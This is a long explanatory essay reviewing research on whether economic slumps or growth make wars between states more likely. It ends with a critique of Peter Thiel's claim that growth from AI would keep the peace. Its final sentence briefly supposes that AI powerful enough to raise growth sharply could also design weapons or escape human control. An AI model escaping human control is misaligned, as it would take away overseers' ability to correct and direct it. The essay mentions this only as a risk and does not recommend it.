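The researchers combined the Correlates of War lists with output and price figures for 60 economies from 1870 to 2023. The lists name the countries that fought each war but not where they fought, so for wars between states the researchers used an encyclopedia of warfare and other histories to locate 1,737 battles and estimate the casualties in each. A country counts as a war site if fighting took place on its territory, using today's borders. The Gulf War has four war sites: Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Israel. The Italian-Turkish War of 1911 has only Libya, although Italy and the Ottoman Empire fought it. Naval battles and fighting on remote islands don't count, so the United States is never a war site, despite Pearl Harbor.

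The result is 694 cases of a war starting on a country's soil, 225 of them in interstate wars. The other 469 are in civil wars, colonial wars and wars of independence, which Federle and colleagues call "other wars".

The 225 interstate cases are less varied than they might seem, because the two world wars account for about 100 of them, according to the list in Federle and colleagues' *Online Appendix to The Price of War* (2025). Whether Belgium's economy was growing in 1913 or 1939, for example, reveals little about why either war began. Prewar economic data exist for only 84 of the 225 cases, and the countries without data are mostly small or poor.

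### Growth in the years before

Federle and colleagues tracked growth at each war site from four years before the war began to four years after, subtracting the country's usual growth and the average for all countries that year. Growth stayed close to normal before interstate wars and dropped sharply once the fighting began. Before other wars, growth was already weak and inflation was rising.

Subtracting the yearly average hides worldwide slumps such as that of 1931, because a country whose output falls as fast as everyone else's looks normal. The comparison can therefore show that countries did not usually have a bad spell of their own before an interstate war, but not whether worldwide slumps make such wars more likely.

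The weak growth before other wars fits the idea that poverty encourages rebellion, which the African rainfall studies did not settle. But rebels and governments often fight on a smaller scale for years before a conflict kills enough people to count as a civil war, and this fighting may have caused some of the weak growth.

### Why countries went to war

Federle and colleagues also classified the motives for each interstate war, using reference works by historians and political scientists. They allowed several motives per war and found about three on average.

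| Motive | Number of wars |
|---|---|
| Nationalism, including independence and empire | 57 |
| Shifts in power, or fear of a rival's arming | 37 |
| Religion or ideology | 35 |
| Long-run economic aims, such as trade routes or resources | 35 |
| Border clashes | 28 |
| Revenge | 18 |
| Domestic politics | 13 |
| Short-run economic trouble | 6 |

The six wars in the last row are the Boxer Rebellion of 1900, the Italian-Turkish War of 1911, Japan's war in China from 1931 to 1933, Italy's conquest of Ethiopia in 1935–36, the Football War between El Salvador and Honduras in 1969, and the Falklands War. The counts add up to 229, which is roughly 75 wars at three motives per war. Short-run economic trouble therefore played an important part in about one war in twelve.

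Federle and colleagues included doubtful cases to remove any war that a downturn might have caused. Their evidence for 1911 is mass emigration from Italy over the previous decade, which suggests lasting poverty more than a slump. The Falklands case is also doubtful, given what the junta's members said under oath.

Federle and colleagues may also have missed some cases. In the War of the Pacific, which began in 1879, Chile took nitrate fields from Bolivia and Peru. They attribute the war to border clashes and long-run economic aims. But Chile was in a deep slump, and the year before the war its government had let the banks stop exchanging notes for metal. Historians who write a page or two about a war tend to describe the quarrel that led to it and may leave out the state of the economy.

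A list of motives also leaves out indirect effects. The Second World War, for example, is not among the six wars, although the Depression helped bring Hitler to power.

### Whether past growth predicts war

The most formal evidence comes from a Granger test, which checks whether knowing the past of one thing improves predictions of another. Federle and colleagues first used only a country's record of war and peace to predict when it would become a war site. They then added its growth over the previous four years and measured how much more accurate the predictions became.

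Adding any four numbers to a model, even random ones, improves the fit a little. The test therefore gives a p-value, the probability of an improvement at least as large as the one observed if growth had nothing to do with war. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real link.

| Added to the prediction | Interstate wars | Other wars |
|---|---|---|
| Past growth | p = 0.601 | p = 0.018 |
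| Past inflation | p = 0.986 | p = 0.196 |
| Both | p = 0.935 | p = 0.029 |

Past growth therefore helps to predict civil and colonial wars but not wars between states. For wars between states, adding four years of growth figures improved the model's fit less than adding four random numbers would on average.

The individual estimates in the appendix are less clear-cut. The odds of becoming the site of an interstate war were about 32 percent higher after a typical low-growth year than after a typical high-growth year, with a margin of error from 3 percent lower to 81 percent higher. For other wars, the odds were about 45 percent higher, with a margin from 4 to 102 percent higher. The two estimates are not clearly different from each other, even though only the second is statistically significant at the usual threshold.

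Other details support the distinction between interstate and other wars, however. Low growth in each of the previous four years pointed toward a higher risk of other wars, but for interstate wars the direction of the relationship changed from year to year. When Federle and colleagues controlled for trade or military spending, the interstate estimate for the latest year fell to about zero. With all their controls it reversed, so that faster growth came before war. These results don't rule out a modest effect of downturns on interstate war, but a large and consistent effect should have shown up more clearly.

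### Attackers and battlefields

These tests predict where a war will take place, so they mostly describe the countries that were attacked. Among countries that fought interstate wars, about 28 percent of those that started one had fighting on their own soil, compared with 43 percent of the others.

In four of the six wars with short-run economic motives, the war sites were the Falkland Islands, Libya, China and Ethiopia, while the countries whose economic troubles supposedly led to war were Argentina, Italy and Japan. A recession in Argentina could not help predict a war on the Falkland Islands, because the analysis uses each country's growth to predict only fighting on its own territory. Federle and colleagues set aside the research on American presidents and recessions because the United States is never a war site in their data.

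They also removed the six wars before running the test. This excluded only one of the 84 war sites with economic data, so it can hardly have changed the result, even though it looks like assuming the answer.

The test shows that countries with weak growth are not noticeably more likely to become the scene of an interstate war. This is evidence against the idea that a slump makes a country more likely to be invaded by a stronger neighbor, but it does not show whether slumps make countries more likely to attack others.

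Fear of future decline is even harder to detect. Federle and colleagues acknowledge that a government might attack because it expects to weaken, and they cite Germany in 1914 and 1939 and Japan in 1941 as plausible examples. The economy had been growing in all three cases, so past growth would give no warning, and no historical data set records what governments expected. They also found that a country with a 10 percent larger economy tends to have about 8 percent more military strength, but that its growth in a given year has no clear relation to its strength. An ordinary recession therefore changes the balance of power very little and gives a government little reason for preventive war, though the expectation of twenty years of stagnation could give it more.

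### Slowdowns and smaller disputes

Jung (2024), in *Economic slowdowns and international conflict*, studied smaller conflicts between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010, treating each country as a possible attacker. He found that a state was more likely to start a military conflict when its growth was slowing. He explains this as diversionary war, in which leaders start conflicts abroad to distract the public from problems at home.

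Jung also expected troubled governments to attack smaller trading partners that depend on them and are less likely to hit back hard. He found this pattern when the attacker was an autocracy and the target a democracy. Political unrest in the attacking country did not make it more likely to choose such a partner, which suggests that economic and political trouble affect the choice of target differently.

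The finding supports only part of the claim that poverty leads to war. Jung measured slowing growth, which doesn't necessarily make a country poorer, and most of the conflicts he counted were far smaller than wars. Federle and colleagues repeated his analysis and found that the effect disappeared when they counted only interstate wars. As an example of the other conflicts, they cite Jung's mention of North Korea's repeated threats.

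One explanation is that governments in economic trouble make more threats but stop before the threats become too dangerous. Another is that there were too few interstate wars between 1950 and 2010 to reveal an effect. Federle and colleagues report their result in a footnote without figures, so it is hard to judge how precise the estimate was.

### How few wars there are

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, counted 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003, or a new one every 1.91 years on average. Following an idea from the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson, he tested whether the wars could have started at random, with the same chance of a new war every year. The gaps between wars fit that pattern.

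This is weak evidence against a strong link with worldwide slumps. If such slumps greatly raised the risk of war, wars would cluster after them, and the gaps between wars should look less random. But a moderate link would be almost impossible to detect. Suppose one year in five is a slump year. By chance alone, about 19 of the 95 wars would start in slump years, and any number from 12 to 26 would be consistent with chance. Slumps would have to raise the yearly risk of war by about 60 percent for the number of wars in slump years to stand out.

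Clauset's own example is the long peace after the Second World War. Large wars, which he defined as having more than about 26,600 battle deaths, began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. But he calculated that the lower rate would have to last another 100 years before anyone could be confident that it wasn't due to chance. A few recessions cover far less time than those 64 years, so they can't settle whether downturns make war more likely.

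Studying individual countries instead of the whole world gives more data, but less than it seems. One of Federle and colleagues' models uses 7,030 yearly observations, but a country becomes the site of an interstate war in only 77 of them. Many of those 77 cases belong to the same wars, so the number of independent events is even smaller.

### War as a cause of decline

The effect of war on wealth is much easier to measure. Federle and colleagues found that in a war of average intensity, with casualties of about 2 percent of the war site's prewar population, output there falls nearly 10 percent below its previous trend. Output is lowest about four years after the war begins. It is still about 5 percent below trend after eight years and takes about twelve years to recover fully, although half of all wars last two years or less. Prices end up about 20 percent higher than they would have been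 without the war, and the stock of buildings and machines shrinks by more than 4 percent.

The size of the loss depends on which wars are in the sample. An earlier version by Federle, Meier and colleagues, also titled *The Price of War*, covered only interstate wars and found an average loss of 20 percent. Their draft on large interstate wars found a loss of 30 percent. The lower published figure covers interstate, civil and colonial wars together.

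Countries that fight only on foreign soil typically lose no output, probably because military spending makes up for lost trade. Even winners lose output if the fighting is on their own soil. A country outside the war whose imports from the war site equaled 3 percent of its GDP beforehand typically ends up with output about 2 percent below trend.

Because war does this much damage, a fair test has to look at growth before the fighting. Even then, a downturn before one war may be the result of an earlier one, because recovery is so slow that some countries are still poorer from one war when the next begins.

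Blomberg and Hess (2002), in *The Temporal Links between Conflict and Economic Activity*, estimated how recession and conflict affect each other, using a model in which a country's chance of either depends on its current state. They concluded that recessions can raise the risk of conflict at home and abroad, and that conflict then makes another recession more likely. Their result for conflict abroad differs from Federle and colleagues' findings, although external conflict is usually a broader category than interstate war. The two studies agree on conflict at home, and a poor country could be caught in a cycle of violence and decline.

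### After the 2008 financial crisis

The financial crisis that began in the United States and spread in 2008 tested the claim on a world scale. In 2009 world output fell for the first time since the 1940s. Latvia and Ukraine each lost about a seventh of their output in one year, and Greece lost about a quarter over five years. None of the three attacked a neighbor, and Greece, which has a long-running dispute with Turkey, cut its military spending steeply.

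The worst global slump since the Depression came during the longest period without a new interstate war since at least 1823. According to Federle and colleagues, the only conflict since 2007 that meets the definition of an interstate war is Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The previous one began in 2003 with the American-led invasion of Iraq. The gap between them was 19 years, and the longest in Clauset's data is 18. At the historical rate, about ten wars would have begun in that time.

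The length of the gap depends on definitions. The war between Russia and Georgia in August 2008 killed too few soldiers to count as a war, and it began before the worst of the crisis. In 2020 Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh, a breakaway region, in a war that killed more than 6,000 soldiers in six weeks. That war is not in Federle and colleagues' list of war sites, perhaps because the region's own unrecognized government was formally one of the parties. A supporter of the claim could reasonably cite it, because Azerbaijan's output had fallen that year with the pandemic and the price of oil. But the dispute dated from the late 1980s, and Azerbaijan had spent years of oil income on the weapons that won it the war.

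The appendix lists new civil wars after 2008 in Mali and Nigeria in 2009, in Libya, Syria and South Sudan in 2011, and in eastern Ukraine in 2014. The economies of Nigeria, Libya and Syria grew in the year before their wars began. Even where past growth helps to predict war on average, it can predict individual wars poorly.

The years after 2008 show that a worldwide slump doesn't have to lead to wars between states, but they are weak evidence of what a slump as deep as the Depression would do. World output fell by about 15 percent between 1929 and 1932, and by at most 2 percent in 2009. Central banks and governments also responded much faster after 2008 than they had in the Depression, and most countries kept their markets open.

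Political effects can also take years to appear. Hitler came to power more than three years after the crash of 1929 and attacked Poland six years after that. But if we allow a delay as long as fourteen years, almost any war can be blamed on some earlier recession. For example, someone could argue that the crisis of 2008 contributed to the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, even though the Russian economy grew by more than 5 percent in 2021.

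### Conflicts since 2023

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden counts smaller conflicts, including any that involve a government and kill at least 25 people in battle in a year. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since the data begin in 1946. There were 65 conflicts involving a government, also a record. Thirteen of them killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the most since 1992. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for about 62 percent of the world's battle deaths.

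The rise did not follow a global downturn. World output per person had grown every year since its sharp fall in the pandemic year of 2020. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, attributes the rise to rivalry between states, border disputes and the spread of fighting in the Middle East. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), a PRIO report on the same data, attributes it to several dormant border conflicts becoming violent at a time of growing international tension.

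The eight conflicts also provide fewer than eight separate pieces of evidence, since Israel took part in several and Pakistan in two. Pakistan comes closest to fitting the claim, because its income per person fell in 2023. But India, whose economy was growing by more than 6 percent a year, launched the air strikes that opened the fighting between the two countries in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir.

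## Evidence that growth makes war more likely

India's economy was growing quickly when it launched air strikes on Pakistan in May 2025. Some researchers think wars usually start when economies are growing, because prosperity gives governments the money to fight and the confidence that they will win, while hardship makes them cautious.

### Confidence before wars

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey made the best-known case for this view in *The Causes of War*, first published in 1973. He studied three centuries of wars and found that leaders were usually optimistic when they began one. According to a review by the Hoover Institution, he also found that war was more likely when optimism about an economic recovery was rising. He rejected the ideas that economic deprivation causes wars and that governments start them to unite a divided country.

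Blainey thought that wars begin when two governments disagree about which of them is stronger. This is the private information problem in the bargaining model. He listed seven things that shape a government's view of its strength, including its armed forces, the likely reactions of other countries, and whether its economy could sustain the war it has in mind. Growth makes war more likely if it makes both governments more confident at the same time.

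Suppose two equally strong countries dispute a territory worth 100. War would cost each of them 10, and each country's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. Both grow 5 percent a year, so the balance never changes, but each government sees its own growth clearly and notices only half of its rival's. After ten years, each thinks it has a 56 percent chance of winning and, after subtracting the cost of war, insists on at least 46. These demands total 92, so the two can still agree. After twenty years, each puts its chances at 62 percent and insists on at least 52, so no division satisfies both. In a shared slump, each government would likewise notice its own losses more than its rival's, so both would become more cautious.

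Some evidence suggests that countries that start wars are overconfident. Harrison and Wolf (2009), in *The Frequency of Wars*, cite a finding that since 1700 the side that started a war has lost about 60 percent of the time. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, Germany's chancellor in 1914, later said that after twenty years of rapid development many Germans had given in to "overestimating our enormous forces". Such overconfidence is compatible with the German generals' fear of Russia, since a government that thinks it is strong now and expects to be weaker soon has two reasons to attack.

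Blainey's publisher, Simon & Schuster, says he found support for his theory in the recent wars in Ukraine and the Middle East when he revised his book for its 2025 edition. But governments that expect to lose usually give way, so those that go to war will mostly be optimistic about winning, whatever the state of the economy. Showing that prosperity makes war more likely requires comparing the wars that began in good times with the good times that passed without war.

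### The largest wars and long upswings

According to the theory of long waves, the world economy alternates between about 25 years of faster growth and rising prices and about 25 years of slower growth and flat or falling prices. Many economists doubt that these waves exist. *Data Analysis 3*, a chapter of the political scientist Joshua Goldstein's 1988 book on the subject, compares the dates of the waves with the battle deaths in 119 wars that great powers fought between 1495 and 1975, spreading each war's deaths over the years it lasted.

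The deadliest wars between great powers came about every fifty years, though the gaps ranged from 28 to 65 years. For nine waves in a row, ending with the First World War, war deaths peaked near the end of an economic upswing. But wars during upswings were larger, not longer or more frequent, so the pattern, even if real, does not show that growth makes war more likely.

Goldstein's main explanation is that only governments with full treasuries can afford a big war. Goldstein's *Toward a Theory of Long Waves* cites the historian Fernand Braudel, who noticed that sixteenth-century wars among Christian states usually followed a boom and stopped soon after a downturn. Spain's bankruptcy in 1596 halted its army. But Braudel also found that fighting between Christians and Muslims tended to coincide with depressions, as did outbreaks of violence against Jews, which partly supports the link between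 hardship and war.

Goldstein's other main explanation is that growing countries need more raw materials and markets, which brings them into conflict with one another abroad. There is little evidence for this. Jaroslav Tir and Paul Diehl studied population growth, which should have a similar effect, and found only a weak increase in disputes between states.

A bigger problem is that Goldstein dated the waves mainly by prices. Wars cause inflation, so a large war will tend to fall near the end of a period of rising prices even if growth played no part in causing it. Goldstein accepts in *A War-Economy Theory of the Long Wave* that wars caused most of the waves in prices. He also reproduces a set of dates based on output, and the timing of the wars looks different against those dates.

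| Period | Average yearly growth of the leading powers | Wars at Goldstein's peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1790–1830 | 1.5% | Napoleonic Wars |
| 1830–1860 | 2.0% | None |
| 1860–1890 | 1.8% | Franco-Prussian War |
| 1890–1910 | 2.1% | None |
| 1910–1950 | 1.7% | First and Second World Wars |
| 1950–1970 | 4.6% | None |

All four peaks in war deaths fall in the periods of slower growth. This is partly because wars hold back growth, and before 1950 growth rates in the faster and slower periods differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point. Still, in Goldstein's account, growth usually starts to slow about ten years before war deaths peak. The largest wars he describes therefore came after long expansions had begun to fade, which is close to Beckley's idea of peaking powers.

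The Second World War is the exception to Goldstein's pattern, because it came soon after a depression, at the start of an upswing. It was also a counterexample to the economist Alvin Hansen's 1932 claim that "Nations do not fight wars after prolonged periods of depression". Goldstein suggests that the First World War had exhausted the great powers without settling which of them would lead, so they fought again as soon as they could afford to. The war fits Blainey's view better, since most of the countries involved were recovering by 1939.

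Goldstein also thinks the popular belief that depressions cause wars comes from one case, the Second World War. He may be right, but when he tested his theory on yearly figures, he stopped at 1935, partly because he considered that war unusual. The test also estimated 75 effects for each variable from 157 years of data, which is far too many for a reliable result.

### Growth and war since 1875

In *Economic Growth and Violent International Conflict* (2010), the political scientist Charles Boehmer studied a global sample of states from 1875 to 1999. He found that growth, measured over several years, raised the risk of conflicts between states that killed people or became wars. He found no support for the idea that economic slowdowns lead to such conflicts.

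Boehmer's explanation is that years of growth increase leaders' resolve, making them less inclined to back down when threatened. Suppose each of two governments in a dispute independently backs down 90 percent of the time, and violence follows only if neither does. Then one dispute in a hundred turns violent. If growth makes one government back down only 80 percent of the time, two in a hundred do, and if it affects both governments equally, four do. By this reasoning, a worldwide boom is more dangerous than a boom in one country.

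Growth in military spending did not raise the risk of conflict in Boehmer's data, so economic growth does not seem to cause wars simply by letting states buy more weapons. This counts against Goldstein's argument about full treasuries, at least for the modern period. A 2025 working paper by Benmelech and colleagues found that higher military spending slightly reduces conflict between pairs of states.

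In *Economic Growth's Catalyzing Effect on War*, Boehmer and Sacko (2023) studied both individual states and pairs of states and again found that growth makes war more likely. They compare growth to a catalyst because it speeds up conflicts whose causes already exist. High and sustained growth makes both leaders and the public more optimistic about using force, so a quarrel they might have settled turns into a war. Trade between the two countries, general openness to trade and democracy in the region all slow this process.

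The correlation between growth and war is more certain than the direction of cause. A government preparing for war can create growth by building weapons, as Germany's did in the 1930s. Boehmer's result on military spending makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation, but factories, railways and fuel plants can help a country prepare for war without appearing in its military budget. The two world wars also involved so many countries that a common cause of growth in the years before them could have a large effect on the correlation.

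### Income levels

These studies concern how fast a country is growing. *Violent Adolescence* (Boehmer and Sobek, 2005) instead examines the level of development and finds that middle-income states are the most likely to get into militarized disputes. Very poor states can rarely afford to send an army far, and very rich ones have less to gain by using force. Russia fits the pattern, since the World Bank classified it as an upper-middle-income country when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

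The hump also explains why earlier researchers found no significant link between income per person and whether states fight. If 1 percent of poor countries, 3 percent of middle-income countries and 1 percent of rich countries get into a dispute each year, a straight line fitted to those figures is flat, so income seems not to matter. Erik Gartzke, a political scientist, lists four studies from 1960 to 1992 that found no such link.

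If Boehmer and Sobek are right, a middle-income country that becomes poorer should become less dangerous to its neighbors, while a rich one should become more dangerous. But they mainly compared countries with very different incomes, and a rich country that loses a tenth of its income still has the economy and government of a rich country. Even Greece did not start behaving like a middle-income power during its slump after 2008.

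### Why rich countries seldom want territory

*To conquer or compel*, by Gartzke and Rohner, presents a formal model in which development makes states better able to fight far from home and less interested in seizing land or resources. In the model, rich states therefore fight fewer wars of conquest but use force more often to make other governments change their policies. These two effects can cancel out in a simple count of conflicts.

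Conquest is less profitable for a rich country because its own workers are expensive and the things it could seize are cheap. Holding a hostile province takes many soldiers, who could earn more at home than the province yields. Buying its oil or grain costs less. Governments that want to change another country's policy do not face this problem, because they can bomb or blockade the country without occupying it.

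The goal of a war also affects who will join it. *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict* (Gartzke, 2023) illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein wanted Kuwait's oil and money, so each ally would have reduced Iraq's share. The United States wanted to restore Kuwait's government and borders, which 33 other countries could support without reducing anyone's benefit.

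Gartzke tested whether this shift in goals makes wars less deadly, using three lists of conflicts. Battle deaths fell as development rose, both for rich countries and for their opponents. He takes this as evidence that rich countries have changed what they fight about, since their weapons would let them kill far more people. But battle deaths leave out most of the harm in some wars. More than 100,000 civilians died violently in Iraq in the years after the American-led invasion of 2003, most of them in fighting that followed the defeat of the Iraqi army.

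In a 2007 article, *The Capitalist Peace*, Gartzke argued that economic development, open financial markets and shared interests explain most of the peace that other researchers credit to democracy. In his account, development makes countries less interested in seizing land. Open markets let a government show its determination without fighting, because a threat that scares off investors costs the country money and is therefore believable. When Gartzke added these factors to his statistical models, democracy was no longer linked to a lower risk of war between two countries.

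In 2011, Allan Dafoe showed that Gartzke's result depended on doubtful statistical choices, such as how Gartzke dealt with missing data, and that democracy still predicted peace after he corrected them. His criticism leaves open whether wealth matters too. Several studies that Gartzke cites found that democracies keep the peace with one another only if they are also prosperous. Since most rich countries are democracies, it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from wealth alone.

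Blainey attacked an older version of the argument, the nineteenth-century liberal belief that free trade would bring peace, which he called the Manchester theory. Its proponents included Richard Cobden and John Bright, according to The Sydney Institute's *The Paradoxes of War*. The usual counterexample is the First World War, because Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers in 1913. Trade and investment may raise the cost of war but still fail to prevent it when leaders expect to win quickly or fear that waiting will be worse.

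### Oil exporters

Oil exporters can become rich without losing interest in fighting over territory, because most of their income comes out of the ground and goes directly to the government. Countries whose net oil exports are at least a tenth of GDP get into militarized disputes over 50 percent more often than other countries. Much of the difference comes from oil states with revolutionary governments, such as Iran after 1979 and Libya under Muammar Gaddafi.

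The political scientist Cullen Hendrix found that oil exporters get into more disputes when oil is expensive, while the price has little effect on countries that do not export it. The theory that poverty causes war would predict the opposite. The extra revenue pays for weapons and lets a leader keep voters or allies happy during a war. Iraq attacked Iran in 1980 and Russia attacked Georgia in 2008, both when oil was expensive.

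The relationship may run partly in the other direction, because conflicts in oil regions raise the price of oil, as in 1973, 1980 and 2026. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 shows that a sudden fall in the price can also be dangerous when an exporter is deep in debt. That single case does not refute Hendrix's result, which describes what usually happens.

An oil boom is also an unusual kind of growth, because it enriches a government without making its workers more productive or its soldiers more expensive. In Gartzke's theory, growth discourages conquest by raising productivity and the cost of soldiers, so a country that grows by building factories and schools should become less interested in its neighbors' land over time.

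### The growing number of disputes

The world's income per person rose about sevenfold between 1870 and 2001. Harrison and Wolf found that the annual number of pairs of countries involved in militarized disputes also rose over this period, by about 2¼ percent a year, or eighteenfold in total. After the two world wars, the number returned to its pre-1914 trend.

The number of countries also grew, from fewer than 50 to more than 180, as empires broke up. This raised the number of possible pairs from about one thousand to over 17,000, nearly in proportion to the rise in disputes. The risk of a dispute between any given pair rose until about 1950 and then fell back to the level of the 1870s. Harrison and Wolf still consider the rising total of disputes alarming, because new states can fight one another and are often created through war.

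Some researchers think economic progress has made war easier to wage. They argue that trade and democracy, which are supposed to reduce the desire for war, also help governments tax and borrow. In *Capitalism at War*, Harrison argues that capitalism lowered the cost of war, though he finds no sign that capitalist countries prefer war.

The statistics do not show that growing wealth caused the rise in disputes. In Harrison and Wolf's analysis, a 10 percent increase in the number of countries is associated with about 16 percent more disputes, while openness to trade is associated with slightly fewer and democracy makes no clear difference. Their method counts each pair of opposing countries in a coalition war as a separate dispute, so a single war like the 1991 Gulf War can add more than thirty. The average distance between countries in conflict fell by half between the 1950s and the 1990s.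 If the increase had come from rich countries using their greater reach to fight farther from home, that distance should have grown.

### How growth and slowdowns could both matter

If Beckley is right that growth gives a country the means for war and a slowdown gives it the motive, both sets of results could be true. The same war can then look like evidence for either theory, depending on how researchers measure growth. Suppose a country grows 6 percent a year for fifteen years, then 2 percent a year for five years, and then attacks its neighbor. A researcher using its average growth over the last ten years, which is 4 percent, would count it as a fast-growing attacker. A researcher looking at changes in the growth rate would count it as an attacker in a slowdown, but neither would find that its people had become poorer.

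The studies also try to predict different things.

| Study | Economic measure | What it tries to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehmer | Growth over several years | Deadly conflict between states | More likely after fast growth |
| Boehmer and Sacko | High, sustained growth | War between states | More likely after fast growth |
| Jung | Slowing growth | Starting a military conflict of any size | More likely in a slowdown |
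| Federle and colleagues | Growth in the previous four years | War between states on a country's own soil | No clear link |

Jung's and Boehmer's results can both be true if governments make more threats in a slowdown but are readier to carry them out in a boom. That would fit with Jung's effect disappearing when Federle and colleagues counted only wars. Their own test may give a different result from Boehmer's because it misses countries that fight only abroad, such as the United States.

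Blomberg and Hess concluded that recessions can raise the risk of conflict abroad, whereas Boehmer found no sign that slowdowns lead to violent conflict between states. Both could be right if recessions raise only the risk of minor incidents, but not if Blomberg and Hess's result holds for serious fighting. Chiozza and Goemans found that, among leaders equally secure in office, growth makes a crisis less likely. If growth made leaders more warlike simply by making them optimistic, it should have made crises more likely.

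Beckley and Boehmer also disagree about slowdowns, but Beckley studied about a dozen great powers and Boehmer studied all states. A pattern that holds only for great powers could easily go undetected in a sample of mostly small countries.

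## The argument that growth from AI would keep the peace

Boehmer's finding that growth makes war more likely conflicts with a popular argument for building AI quickly, which is that only fast growth can prevent widespread violence. The argument's best-known supporter is Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. Thiel has not set it out in one place, but its steps appear in his interviews since 2019. He argues that without growth, people fight because they can gain only at one another's expense. He also argues that AI is the main source of growth left, so slowing it down is more dangerous than building it.

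### Thiel's reasons

In *Political Violence and Distraction Theories*, a transcript of a 2019 podcast interview, Thiel says that legislatures work by trading favors and that growth makes the trades possible. Suppose a government divides a budget of 100 equally among five groups. If the budget grows by 3 percent, the government can give one group a 15 percent raise without taking anything from the others. If the budget does not grow, the same raise requires cutting the other four groups' shares by almost 4 percent each.

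Thiel notes that parliamentary government has lasted for about as long as rapid growth has, and that when growth stopped in the 1930s, political systems turned fascist or communist. He expects a world without growth to be "a much more violent or a much more deformed world". In such a world, governments might use more force against their own citizens, countries might fight over fixed shares, or people might be quiet only because they smoke marijuana all day. He accepts that violence can also occur during rapid growth, so he treats growth as necessary for peace but not sufficient.

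He thinks technological progress slowed around 1970 in almost every field except computing. According to a critical article in The Nation (2025), he has worried about this stagnation for many years. He told The New York Times in June 2025 that without AI almost nothing would be happening.

For the last step of his argument, he said in a 2022 interview for the Hoover Institution that unrestrained technology could end in catastrophe, but that stopping it everywhere would take a world government with real power. That government might have to monitor every laptop to prevent anyone from writing dangerous AI, for example. He thinks people worry far more about a technological catastrophe than about such a government, and wants them to worry about both equally.

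Most of this concerns order within countries. Thiel mentions wars between states only as a possibility, and the political catastrophe he fears most is tyranny. His interviews are therefore better evidence for his views on democracy than for any theory of war.

### Growth and tolerance within countries

The economist Benjamin Friedman made the scholarly case for the first step in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). He argued that people judge how well off they are by comparing themselves with their own past and with the people around them. Only the first comparison can improve for everyone at once. When incomes rise, people care less about how they compare with others, so they more easily accept immigrants, minorities and spending on the poor. When incomes stall, they try to protect their position relative to others.

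Friedman linked hard times in the United States in the 1880s and early 1890s to segregation laws and hostility toward immigrants, and the boom after the Second World War to the civil rights laws of the 1960s. But he treated the Great Depression as an exception, because Americans responded to it with the New Deal and a more generous government. This is a big exception, since the Depression was the worst slump in the country's history. Perhaps slow stagnation divides people because some still get ahead, while a loss that hits nearly everyone unites them.

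Thiel's example of the 1930s is weaker than it sounds. Fascists ruled Italy before the Depression, Russia turned communist in 1917, and no country turned communist in the 1930s. Several democracies, including the United States, survived the Depression. Parliamentary government has also survived with very little growth. British income per person grew by well under 1 percent a year between 1770 and 1830, and in 1832 Parliament gave more people the vote.

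Italy did not see the violence Thiel predicts, even though its income per person was about the same in 2019 as in 2000. Populist parties gained power there, as Friedman would expect. But Italy remained a democracy, its murder rate fell by more than half, and it did not become a danger to its neighbors. Thiel could reply that Italy stayed stable with the help of richer European countries that were still growing.

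He also applies the argument to China. In the Hoover interview he suggests that the Communist Party could allow some freedom while the economy grew 8 percent a year, but had to tighten control once growth slowed. That may be part of the explanation, but he also points out that China was already keeping out the big American internet companies in 2000, 2005 and 2010, when its economy was growing by about 8 to 11 percent a year.

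### What carries over to war between states

The most plausible link between Friedman's argument and war is democracy. If growth supports democracy, and democracies rarely fight one another, then growth should lead to fewer wars in the long run. But this argument holds only if growing countries become democratic. The Hoover interviewer, Peter Robinson, quoted a 1996 prediction by the foreign policy analyst Henry Rowen that growth would make China a democracy by about 2015. China grew as Rowen expected but did not become a democracy.

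Legislatures and rival states also settle disputes differently. A legislature that cannot agree on a budget may stop working, and voters may then turn to a strongman. Two governments that cannot enlarge what they share can leave the division as it is and avoid the losses of a war.

Growth can help, however, if a war would interrupt it. In the earlier example of a territory worth 100, both countries accept any split that gives each between 40 and 60. If each country would also lose 15 in future growth by going to war, both would accept anything between 25 and 75. Governments that expect no growth lack this extra reason to compromise, but they would still accept a split between 40 and 60.

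Whether growth keeps the peace depends on where it comes from. Growth that relies on trade and foreign investment gives a government something to lose by attacking its partners, but growth from machines at home may not, especially if the machines can keep running during a war. So even if growth has sometimes kept the peace, growth from AI might not do so in the same way. It could also make some countries much stronger than others.

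Thiel's deeper theory of violence also fits badly with his solution. He follows the philosopher René Girard, who taught him at Stanford and believed that people want things because others want them. If that is right, people will still compete for the same positions and possessions when everyone is richer. For example, two countries that both want to be the leading power in Asia would still be rivals if their incomes doubled.

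### How much growth would come from AI

AI may be the main source of growth left in the richest countries, but poorer countries can still grow quickly by adopting technology that others already have, and worldwide income per person has kept rising. The stagnation Thiel describes is a slowdown in invention and in Western living standards, so it cannot explain much about wars elsewhere.

Thiel also doubts how much AI will do. In the 2019 interview, he said he did not see automation happening and told people to look for it in productivity figures. AI models could not yet do much of a programmer's work then, but in 2025 he still compared AI to the internet in the late 1990s and was not sure it would end the stagnation. That December, The Spectator published an interview with him under a title taken from his own words, *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025).

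If AI is about as important as the internet was, it would probably do little for peace. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, American productivity grew almost 3 percent a year, roughly double its earlier rate. The United States still bombed Serbia and invaded Afghanistan and Iraq during that decade, though the boom did not cause those wars.

The argument is more persuasive if AI turns out to be much more powerful than Thiel expects, perhaps enough to raise growth to 10 percent a year. But AI that powerful could probably also design weapons, replace soldiers or escape human control. An opponent can accept a high estimate of AI's economic benefits and still reject the conclusion, because the same capabilities make AI more dangerous.

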